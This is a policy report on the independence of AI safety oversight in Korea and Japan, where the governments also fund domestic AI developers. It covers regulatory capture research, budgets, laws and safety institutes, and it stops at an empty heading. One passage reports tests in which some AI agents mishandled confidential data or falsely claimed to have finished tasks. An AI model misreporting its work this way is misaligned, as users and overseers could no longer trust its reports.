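# Can independent AI safety oversight survive a close partnership between state and industry? Evidence from Korea, Japan and Taiwan

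## What does it mean for a regulator to be independent of firms the state supports?

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law. It also plans a 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) equity investment in building a frontier AI model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026).

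In AI safety oversight, public bodies find out whether an AI system could do serious harm and make its developer deal with the danger. The governments of Japan and Taiwan also fund and promote AI companies that their own officials oversee. The AI laws in Korea, Japan and Taiwan are less than two years old, so most of the evidence on how officials behave when they oversee companies their government supports comes from older industries, such as nuclear power and semiconductors.

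### Six steps of oversight

Suppose a company is about to release a model that may be able to help an amateur hack into a hospital's network. A regulator that wants to respond must do six things, and it can lose its independence in any one of them while keeping it in the others.

1. Set a rule. The regulator decides how much hacking ability is too much without safeguards. It should hear the company's objections about cost, and it needs to be able to overrule them.
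2. Obtain information. Officials need the company's test results and incident records, and the legal power to demand them. They also need some source that the company does not control, such as outside researchers or the company's own employees, because otherwise they cannot tell what is missing.
3. Test. This takes staff with the right skills, computing power and access to the model before release. In many countries the job falls to an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards but usually has no power to punish. Its findings then count only if some other body acts on them.
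4. Decide. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence justifies holding the model back. That person should not also answer for the model's commercial success, or need permission from someone who does.
5. Punish. The regulator needs a penalty large enough for the company to care about, and some assurance that a minister will not cancel it.
6. Publish. Officials need to be able to release what they found and what they ordered without clearance from the developer or its sponsors in government.

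### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is what the law grants a regulator, such as its own budget and staff and fixed terms for its leaders. Actual independence is how freely it decides in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how researchers score both. They score formal independence from the statutes, giving a regulator a higher score if its head serves a long term, if politicians cannot easily overturn its decisions, if its money comes from fees rather than the government, and if it sets its own salaries. They score actual independence by how often people move between the regulator and politics or industry, how often the regulator meets with politicians or firms, who influences its budget, and how much outsiders shape its decisions.

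Maggetti compared the two scores for 16 European regulators and found that differences in formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), however, found that formal independence mattered a good deal, as did the rule of law and the number of veto players (political actors whose agreement a decision requires). It covered regulators in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries and used the turnover of chief executives as a proxy for actual independence, including how often they left within six months of a change of government.

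These results conflict less than they seem to. Sixteen cases are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and the statistical uncertainty in Maggetti's estimate is larger than the estimate. Turnover is also a weak measure of independence, since the head of a regulator might keep the job for ten years by avoiding conflict with ministers. Legal protection most likely helps but does not guarantee much. None of these regulators is in Asia, so even this conclusion may not apply to Korea, Japan or Taiwan.

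This research is also hard to apply to firms the state supports because it treats independence from politicians and independence from industry as separate, although there is some evidence that more of one can mean less of the other. Maggetti expected regulators to be less independent in economies with dense networks between business and government. Hanretty and Koop recount that he found the opposite for independence from politicians, and suggested that relying on industry helps a regulator resist ministers: "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters". But if the minister wants the company to succeed as much as its managers do, the regulator cannot rely on either for protection against the other.

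Several arrangements can lead a government to want a firm to succeed. A national champion is a domestic company that the state favours because it counts the company's success as a national goal. Co-investment is public money put into a company or project alongside private money, whether as shares, loans or equipment. A body has a dual mandate if it must both promote an industry and police it. These arrangements often occur together, but a government can also own shares through one ministry and regulate through a wholly separate agency. In nuclear power, states have agreed by treaty to keep safety regulation effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear energy, but no comparable treaty duty exists for AI.

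Governments dealt with a version of this problem when they opened telecoms and energy markets to competition. The state often still owned the dominant company, and private investors would not enter unless they believed the regulator would treat them fairly. Gilardi and Maggetti offer this as one reason why utility regulators have more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines or the environment. If that is right, there will probably be less pressure to make AI safety regulators independent, because the people an unsafe product might harm are usually scattered and do not know in advance that they will be harmed, whereas investors who might lose money to a biased telecoms regulator have a strong reason to insist on safeguards.

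Formal independence also leaves some ordinary channels of influence open. In an OECD survey, over half of the regulators placed no restrictions on the jobs their professional staff could hold before or after working there. Armiento (2019) lists five areas that a regulator should attend to under OECD guidance: clarity about its role, transparency and accountability, finance, leadership, and staff behaviour. A regulator with a dual mandate lacks a clear role from the start, because its officials have to decide for themselves which duty comes first.

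### When does leniency amount to capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently favours the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. People allege it after almost every disaster, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that most such claims go further than their evidence supports. Their definition also requires that the industry itself caused the regulator's bias, knowingly and by its own actions.

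The first is a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one clear enough that argument or evidence could show it to be wrong. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that this account can come from statutes, because elected representatives passed them. This works less well when a statute has several aims. Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the AI industry as well as trust in AI, so a ministry that goes easy on a developer can say it is carrying out the law. A critic would then have to argue from the act's specific safety duties.

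There must then be evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. There must also be evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

If a ministry announces a year without fines under a new AI law and companies are pleased, that alone is weak evidence that industry has captured the ministry. The ministry may have no trained inspectors yet, may think that small firms need time to learn the rules, or may have misjudged the danger. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists other innocent explanations for a match between what regulators do and what firms want, including the possibility that the public and the industry want the same thing on some points. Stronger evidence of capture would be something like a draft that included fines, a company's campaign against that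 draft, and a final text changed to suit the company without any good public reason.

Neither a motive nor a prediction proves that an industry captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator, because it would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, perhaps the best American example of capture, yet even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that such a high standard of proof may cause them to miss real cases, but they consider false findings of capture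 more common.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again. They also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out of a market from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the main worry for AI safety, although a national champion might well want both kinds, with light duties for itself and heavy ones for foreign rivals.

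The Carpenter and Moss test counts a decision as capture only if industry intended and caused it, so it can miss failures of oversight when the state supports a firm. Ministry officials might sincerely believe that the national model must come out before its foreign competitors, and approve it without proper scrutiny even though no company lobbied them. This is not capture under the test, but a hospital using the model faces the same risk as if a company had lobbied. State ownership also makes the test harder to apply, because it is unclear whether pressure from a ministry that holds shares comes from government or industry. The test is still useful for working out who bent a rule, but a separate standard is needed to settle whether a regulator would ever act against a favoured company.

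### Does closeness corrupt or inform?

A developmental state steers industrial growth through credit, licences and close contact with firms. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the idea famous in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. He contrasted Japan with regulatory states such as the United States, whose governments oversaw the rules of competition and mostly let markets decide which industries should exist. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) argued that Korea's subsidies worked because the government demanded results in return, above all exports, and penalised firms that performed badly. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) described how Taiwan's officials steered investment with credit, trade controls and public enterprises. These officials could refuse a company, but they did so to promote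 growth, which the company wanted too. A state organised to cut off firms that miss export targets may be bad at holding back a product that would sell well. None of the three books is about safety, but they give some reason to expect that close ties to industry will compromise oversight, because officials whose careers depend on an industry's success will tend to treat its dangers as someone else's responsibility.

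The best-known argument that officials can be close to industry and still decide against it comes from the sociologist Peter Evans, who called this combination "embedded autonomy". *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) compares how Brazil, India and Korea built up their computer industries. Officials gain autonomy through recruitment on merit and long careers that make them loyal to their service. They are embedded through standing ties to firms, through which they learn what is feasible and what is going wrong. Evans thought each was dangerous without the other, because a bureaucracy with no ties acts without knowing the industry, and one with ties but no cohesion ends up serving the firms. His argument suggests that close ties would also inform AI regulators, since an official who talks to a developer's engineers every week may know which safeguards are weak long before an outsider could find out.

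*Regulatory capture and quality* extends this idea with a formal model in which an industry can spend effort on pure influence, or on influence that also produces information and reduces the regulator's uncertainty. Because the industry produces this information partly in the hope of winning the regulator over, making officials wholly immune to capture is not generally the best policy. It is unclear how far this applies to safety, since a developer has much more reason to explain what a rule would cost than to volunteer evidence that its own model is dangerous. The OECD's *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025) discusses both the benefits of legitimate engagement with companies and the risks of undue influence, and notes that the two are hard to tell apart.

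Both expectations could be true at different steps of a regulator's work. Closeness to firms plausibly helps officials obtain information and run tests but makes it harder for them to decide, punish and publish. If so, the records of older industries should contain cases in which officials knew about a danger early and did nothing. If closeness mostly helps officials learn about dangers and does little to stop them acting, those who knew early should have issued orders early. If officials in close partnerships knew no more than anyone else, the case for the partnership as a safety arrangement is weak.

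### Credible enforcement against a favoured firm

Enforcement against a favoured firm is credible if it meets four conditions.

The order has to impose a substantial burden on the company, such as delaying a release, withdrawing a product or paying a fine large enough to affect its plans. How large the fine must be depends on the company.

The regulator also has to act before the company has collected most of the gain from breaking the rule, and before the harm occurs if the regulator knew of the danger. Prosecutions after a disaster may be just and may deter others, but they do not show that the regulator could have stopped the company beforehand.

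The regulator has to publish the order. Talking privately with the company's managers might work well, but outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had acted at all. The published version can leave out details that would help an attacker.

Finally, the order has to survive political pressure. If a minister reverses it, the legislature cuts the regulator's budget in response, or the official who signed it is soon moved to another post, other officials will learn to avoid such orders. An order that nobody in government minded is weaker evidence of independence than one that powerful people tried and failed to undo. For example, a heavy fine on a foreign company is little evidence of how the regulator would treat a partly state-owned domestic one.

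A regulator that everyone fears may rarely have to punish anybody, so a lack of enforcement orders could mean that it is very strong or very weak. The informative cases are those in which there was something to enforce, because a favoured company broke a rule or officials knew of a serious danger. A single success in such a case proves that enforcement was possible under the conditions of the time. A company planning its next release would have good reason to expect enforcement only after several successes, preferably under different governments.

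## Who funds AI in Korea, and who enforces its safety rules?

MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act, runs the contest that decides which companies will build Korea's national AI models, and is preparing to invest in a frontier model. The country's AI safety institute belongs to a research body under the same ministry.

### From free chips to shares

The ministry launched the national foundation model project in June 2025 to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the goal was at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models. The ministry picked five teams, supplied them with graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), and planned to drop the weakest at each stage so that the rest could have more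 GPUs.

Teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. The startup Motif Technologies, which had joined to fill a vacant place, was eliminated in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). That left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The first two belong to chaebol, the large family-controlled business groups that dominate Korean industry.

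All this was cheap by the standards of frontier AI. It had cost 200 billion won so far, or about $150 million, according to the headline of Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). After the American company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Korean officials and developers concluded that a few hundred or a thousand GPUs per team were too few to stay competitive. The new frontier project would instead use 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs for a single effort. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. His target, in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, is a model close to the best Chinese ones.

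The ministry first planned to give this work to the two winners of the existing contest. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that this would have raised support from about 1,000 GPUs per company to more than 10,000, and that people would have accused the ministry of favouring those two. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new competition and to replace grants with equity. Nam reported that Ryu gave another reason for taking equity, that it would give the public part of the returns.

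Equity may well be fairer to taxpayers and to losing companies. But it also gives the state more to lose than a grant does if a safety order delays a product.

The state's share of the resulting company is unclear. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, told the audit that the plan combined 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion won from private investors. If everyone bought shares in a single company on equal terms, the state would hold a little under a third. Ryu has spoken only of private money that "matches" the government's, which could mean a public share nearer half. In October Bae had still not decided whether to set up a special purpose company (a new company created just for this project) or invest some other way. The ministry had also not decided whether to admit foreign investors.

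The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances of the investment, but officials have not announced which public body will hold the shares. The choice makes some difference, because if the bank held them, the ministry could order a suspension without a loss on its own books. But Bae said at the same audit that the project had to succeed and that its failure could seriously affect the national economy. A minister who believes this has a strong reason to avoid delay, whoever owns the shares.

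Park also complained that the ministry had not handed over even an internal proposal for a project of this size. Bae replied that some preparatory meetings had minutes and others did not, and that the ministry had supplied everything on record. He would not release the first draft of the budget request because the budget authorities objected, but he offered to let lawmakers read it.

### What the National Assembly approved

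The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported that the money for frontier AI was due to come through a new Future Response Fund. The government created the fund from unusually high tax revenue during a semiconductor boom. The fund was the most disputed part of the budget, and the parties agreed to cut its spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

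The AI project kept almost all of its proposed funding. The final budget has 4.6 trillion won, against the 4.7 trillion the government requested, for the GPUs, data and skilled people needed to start on a top-tier model, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The difference may be rounding, because the items in the ministry's proposal came to 4.675 trillion: 3.85 trillion for GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for a training programme, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The published budget line does not mention shares, so the vote secured the money but may not have settled the terms on which a company will get it.

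The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient of the investment around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The contest among LG, SK Telecom and Upstage should also produce its two finalists in February, and the frontier programme would begin in March, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Finalists get no automatic place in the programme, though Ryu is considering giving them some incentive or priority.

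MSIT's AI budget for 2027 is about 9.4 trillion won. In the government's proposal, this was 84% more than in 2026 and 57% of all state spending on AI. The budget includes 250 billion won for a free chatbot and AI agents for the general public. The ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide them, which makes it a customer too. SK Telecom therefore competes for the ministry's chips, supplies its public service and may become a partner in the frontier company, while the ministry must oversee its compliance with the AI Basic Act.

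The Public Growth Fund, which is outside the ministry and combines state and private finance, is a larger pool of money. It has 150 trillion won to invest over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. It had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies by the end of November 2026 and plans to invest over 10 trillion more in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, announced these figures. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said that finance and AI "can create a virtuous cycle for each other's growth engine". The commission does not judge whether AI models are safe, but it oversees the financial companies it is encouraging to back AI, so MSIT is not the only Korean regulator that also promotes the AI industry.

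### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Most of its safety duties fall on two kinds of system.

High-impact AI means systems used in areas such as medical devices, loan screening, hiring and energy supply, where a mistake could seriously affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. A company that offers such a system must have a plan for managing its risks, explain its results as far as the technology allows, keep people in charge of it and document these steps.

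High-performance AI means models trained with an exceptional amount of computing. The act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. Of the act's duties, these would matter most for a model that could help someone hack into a hospital.

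When the act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model anywhere met the test. Korean models have probably remained below its computing threshold. The ministry now provides a team with roughly a thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips. In six months of continuous training at ordinary efficiency, that many chips would perform between 1 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at most about a third of the threshold. This is a rough estimate because the teams also have their own chips.

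With ten thousand Vera Rubin GPUs, the frontier project could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten weeks, or sooner if the developer trained at lower numerical precision. The first Korean company subject to the act's strictest safety duties may therefore be the one in which the state has just bought a large stake.

MSIT can demand documents from a company and inspect it. If MSIT finds a breach of the safety duties, it can order the company to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, but a company that breaches its safety duties can be fined for it only if it then disobeys that order.

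The fine is about six millionths of the planned public investment and less than a tenth of the budgeted price of one GPU for the frontier project. Korea's separate privacy regulator fined SK Telecom more than 4,000 times as much over a data leak. The fine alone fails the substantial burden test, because no developer with a frontier model to sell would change its plans to avoid it.

Obeying an order to suspend a service could be very expensive for a company, but the penalty under the act for refusing would again be 30 million won. The ministry would have to rely on the company's concern for its reputation, or on its own control of funding, which the act does not provide. A developer that needs the ministry's GPUs has far more to lose if that support ends than from any fine. State funding might therefore strengthen enforcement, if the ministry were willing to withhold it from a company that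 it also wanted to succeed.

For now the ministry is hardly using even the powers it has. It announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, with an exception for cases of serious harm. That exception lets the ministry act after people have been hurt, which is too late if it already knew of the danger. The grace period will end no earlier than 22 January 2027, a few weeks before the ministry is due to choose the company it will invest in.

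An industry association runs a help desk for companies that are unsure of their duties. Companies may ask it franker questions than they would ask an inspector, and startups without lawyers need the help. But this arrangement makes an association that answers to AI companies the first to advise on doubtful cases, such as whether a product counts as high-impact.

### Did safety count in the contest?

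The ministry could use its funding to make companies take safety seriously, but the second round of its contest for the national model had no separate score for safety. It awarded 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of ability), 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user judgement.

According to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an American company's measure of how well models handle agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general questions. The other 15 came from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public agency.

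Safety may have counted within the experts' 35 points. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, and the AI safety institute ran safety tests for the project. But the experts' scores for the best and worst teams differed by only 2.4 points, so safety probably had little effect on which teams survived. LG came third of the four teams, with 69.0 points to SK Telecom's 70.6. No public figure shows how many points an unsafe model would have lost, or whether any result would have disqualified it.

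The contest did show that the ministry can refuse well-known companies. It eliminated Naver Cloud, which belongs to one of the country's largest internet companies, and later Motif, whose model scored highest of the four on the American index. As in the industrial policy that Amsden described, support depended on results. But those results were ability and usefulness, and a ministry gives up much less by dropping a weak competitor than by holding back a strong one.

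The ministry also consults the teams about how it will score them. It discussed the third-round criteria with the three remaining companies, and an official said the basic goal was to obtain an excellent model. Experts who advised on that round mostly asked for a wider range of benchmarks and clearer measures of usefulness, though one of them, Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, included security among the things a Korean model should get right (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

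After Motif objected to its elimination and demanded the detailed scores, the ministry published them in full on 27 August. So the state can release unflattering comparisons of domestic models when a company presses for them.

### Six people to test the models

Safety results have mostly stayed private. Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but published only the models' names and the kinds of test it had run, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). The main exception was Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. In June 2026 the institute released its first detailed report, on joint tests with its counterpart in Singapore. The tests showed that AI agents which did their tasks well could still mishandle confidential data, and that some claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools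 it required. The report identified the models only by letters, so a hospital choosing among them could not tell which products had these problems.

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company concerned refuses. He added that some models might remain anonymous at a company's request. This is an improvement on a bare list, but companies can still block publication, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so.

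People in the industry have suggested that the institute did not publish its results because they would have exposed a gap between foreign models and domestic ones, including those in the ministry's contest. This is conjecture that no document or named official supports, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as agreements with developers or doubts about new test methods. It would be more plausible if the institute began publishing poor results for foreign models while withholding those for the national champions.

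The institute's place in government gives people some reason to suspect this. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body under MSIT. Its evaluation office had seven people in September 2026, and one of them worked on law and standards. That left six to find out by experiment whether a model could assist a cyberattack, give dangerous biological information or be talked out of its safeguards. They had five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. These figures come from material that the office of the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute, which 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, set beside those of other countries:

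| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 | no figure | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | over 80 |
| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | no figure | about 122 |

The Korean figure counts only the people who test models, while the others seem broader, so the real gap is probably narrower than the table suggests, but it is still large. The institute's budget for the year would buy about 23 of the 10,000 GPUs planned for the frontier project. Lee's office doubted that the institute could properly test models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a Korean model meant to rival the best Chinese ones may well be that large.

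More staff would not by itself get the institute access to companies' models. In a November interview published by 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim said that companies do not let the institute test their models just because it wants to. He wants diplomacy and new rules to secure access before models are released. At present, much of that access depends on goodwill, including cooperation agreements that the ministry or the institute signed with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic between April and June 2026.

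Kim also said that the institute supplies evidence but does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government make those decisions. For a model in the frontier project, the government would decide together with a company it partly owns.

The institute plans to gather some information that developers do not control. In November it and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, and it hopes to open a website early in 2027 where the public can report harmful AI behaviour. These reports should help with faults that users can see, but they will not reveal test results that a company has kept to itself. To get those, the institute would need a legal right to see the company's records, or an employee willing to disclose them under whatever protection Korean whistleblower law gave at the time.

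### From the AI companies into government

Bae ran LG AI Research before he became science minister in 2025. His former employer is now one of the three contestants left in his ministry's contest and a plausible candidate for the frontier investment. Ha Jung-woo, the country's first presidential AI secretary, had led Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. He left to run for parliament, lost, and returned in August 2026 as standing vice chairman of the presidential council that coordinates AI policy, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). The post has ministerial rank. Ha promised to "remove obstacles facing the industry", citing slow approvals for data centres as an example.

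Movement between industry and government counts against a regulator's actual independence, but it has an obvious benefit in Korea. Few people there have led the development of a large model, and a minister who has is harder to mislead about what a safeguard costs or whether a test is serious.

The contest offers no clear sign that either man helped his former company. Naver Cloud lost in the first round, while Ha was still in the president's office. LG survived both rounds under Bae but finished third in the second, behind SK Telecom and Upstage. This falls far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for evidence of capture. Bae's ministry has not yet faced a case that called for a safety order against LG. Such a case would be a harder test than scoring a contest, because the ministry would have to impose a loss on Bae's former colleagues and perhaps on its own investment.

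### The case for light rules, and the proposals to change them

The government argues first that depending on foreign AI is dangerous. In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Ha warned that such controls could return at any time. Bae has written that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could grow far wider. On this view, a rule that slows Korean developers itself weakens the country's security, and a grace period gives companies time to learn an unfamiliar law. Kim, too, has said that Korean evaluations should not add to companies' burdens, and he wants other countries to accept Korean results so that developers don't have to repeat similar tests abroad.

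While Korean models trail the leaders, strict duties on Korean developers alone would prevent little harm. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would have little reason to pick a weaker Korean model over a stronger foreign one.

The argument gets weaker as the frontier project succeeds. Bae justifies the project partly as a response to cyber threats, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses to repair them can usually also help people exploit them. The ministry has to prepare to test such a model before it exists, because evaluators take time to recruit and train. The need to let companies adjust might justify a year without fines, but it does not justify keeping the maximum fine at 30 million won afterwards or letting a developer veto publication.

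Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the president's own party, has called for an amendment to the AI Basic Act that would give the safety institute legal independence, with its own budget and control over its appointments. The change would make it harder for the ministry to underfund the institute or replace a troublesome director. Testing would probably improve most, because the institute could hire on its own terms.

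The amendment alone, though, would not let the institute test a model if its developer refused. The institute would also need the right to access models before release and to publish without the developer's consent, and a separate budget provides neither. An independent institute that found a serious danger in the state-backed model would still have to take its evidence to MSIT, unless the amendment also moved the power to order a suspension.

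## Who funds AI in Japan and Taiwan, and who oversees it?

Japan and Taiwan split the work of funding and overseeing AI among several bodies, whereas Korea gives it to MSIT. In Japan, the Cabinet Office administers the AI law, while the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) finances AI models and chips. In Taiwan, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the authority under the AI law, the Ministry of Digital Affairs writes the risk framework, and each industry's regulator makes the binding rules. Splitting the work could make oversight more independent, but neither country's AI law yet lets anyone fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model.

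### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, the act is a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets broad policy and leaves detailed rules to later legislation. Most of its duties therefore fall on the government.

The act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to. An office in the Cabinet Office does its staff work. The headquarters draws up a Basic Plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. It has four policies: wider use of AI, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and a lasting transformation of society. The government must review the plan at least once a year. According to Japan Herald's *Japan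 to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, it published a draft revision after only six months, with the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

The headquarters also issues guidelines under the act. The current ones, from December 2025, recommend that developers assess the risks of their systems, prevent misuse and deal with unintended behaviour. They set no mandatory standards or penalties (Clifford Chance, *Still no fines, still no mandates*, 2026). The act itself imposes a general duty on companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy, but sets no penalty for breaching it.

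Article 16 gives officials their only tool for dealing with a particular company. It lets the government collect information about AI and analyse cases in which improper use or development of AI has violated people's rights. Based on its findings, the government can give guidance, advice and information and take "other necessary measures", which the act does not define. While the bill was before the Diet, the Japanese press expected the government to name offending companies publicly. A minister might argue that Article 16 allows this, but the guidelines do not mention it, so a company cannot be sure that it would be named.

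An expert on the government panel now reviewing the act pointed out that Article 16 also applies only after someone's rights have been violated, and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when there is only a risk of a violation. If officials learned that a new model could help an amateur hack into a hospital, they could ask the developer to delay its release but could not require the developer to answer.

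Businesses get more detailed advice from the separate AI Guidelines for Business, which METI publishes with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). These guidelines, which are also voluntary, set out what AI developers, providers and business users should each do about matters such as safety, fairness and transparency. The ministries issued version 1.2 in March 2026 and are already revising its account of AI risks. An expert group has met three times since August to discuss the revision, and the organisers withheld their briefing papers each time, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The group publishes summaries of its minutes, so outsiders can follow the topics discussed but cannot see which risks officials proposed to add or leave out.

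### A safety institute under the industry ministry

Ten ministries and five public agencies founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under METI, hosts both the institute and the expert group on the business guidelines. The institute is about five times as large as the evaluation office of its Korean counterpart. According to Hamamoto's *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, the Basic Plan takes Britain's institute as its model and sets a long-term target of 200 staff for the Japanese institute.

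Having so many founders could protect the institute a little, because METI would find it harder to suppress a result that the cabinet's security officials also wanted to see. But IPA handles the institute's budget and staffing, and IPA answers to METI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's job is to support the government, and it has no power to give orders. Its best-known publications are guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. The guides help companies test their own products, but a hospital can't use them to find out which product is safe. The institute's overview of the field, *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), covers strategies, laws, guidelines and organisations, but has no section on the results of testing models.

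The information the public does get comes from the companies. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency. Under it, developers can fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty-five organisations had done so by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies. The reports make it easier to compare what developers promise. But each developer chooses whether to take part and describes its own work, so a company with an alarming test result could leave it out.

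### METI's money

Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was 502.7 billion yen (about $3.2 billion). White & Case break it down as follows.

| Purpose | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| Strengthening AI development | 455.9 |
| Speeding up the use of AI | 43.8 |
| Transforming society | 1.9 |
| AI governance | 1.1 |

The largest single item was 387.3 billion yen from METI for a domestic foundation model that can handle several kinds of data and control robots. That is about 350 times the governance budget line, though the comparison exaggerates the gap. According to figures from the Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon, the Japanese institute alone has more than 9 billion yen, so much of Japan's safety spending must appear elsewhere in its accounts. Even by those figures, METI's model would receive about 40 times as much as the institute.

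METI also has a stake in Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Japan. In November 2025, METI planned to buy 100 billion yen of shares that fiscal year and more than 150 billion yen the next, and to bring total public support to about 2.9 trillion yen by the 2027 fiscal year. The state also receives a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions.

Rapidus makes chips, not AI models, so safety rules for models would rarely apply to it directly. The government's stake in Rapidus matters more because IPA, the agency that hosts the AI Safety Institute, holds it. A 2025 law allowed METI to invest through IPA. The people who test models need not be involved with the shares, and a strict test of a chatbot would do Rapidus little harm. But IPA's leaders now answer to METI for both a very large investment in the AI supply chain and the body that is supposed to find dangers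 in AI.

The domestic foundation model creates a more direct conflict of interest. METI pays for the model, helps write the voluntary rules for it and oversees the agency whose staff would test it. Testing should matter a lot for this model because a robot that misunderstands an instruction can injure someone. However, METI does not administer the AI Promotion Act, so a Japanese official, unlike one at Korea's MSIT, could in principle act against the model without being responsible for its budget.

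### When a company does not answer

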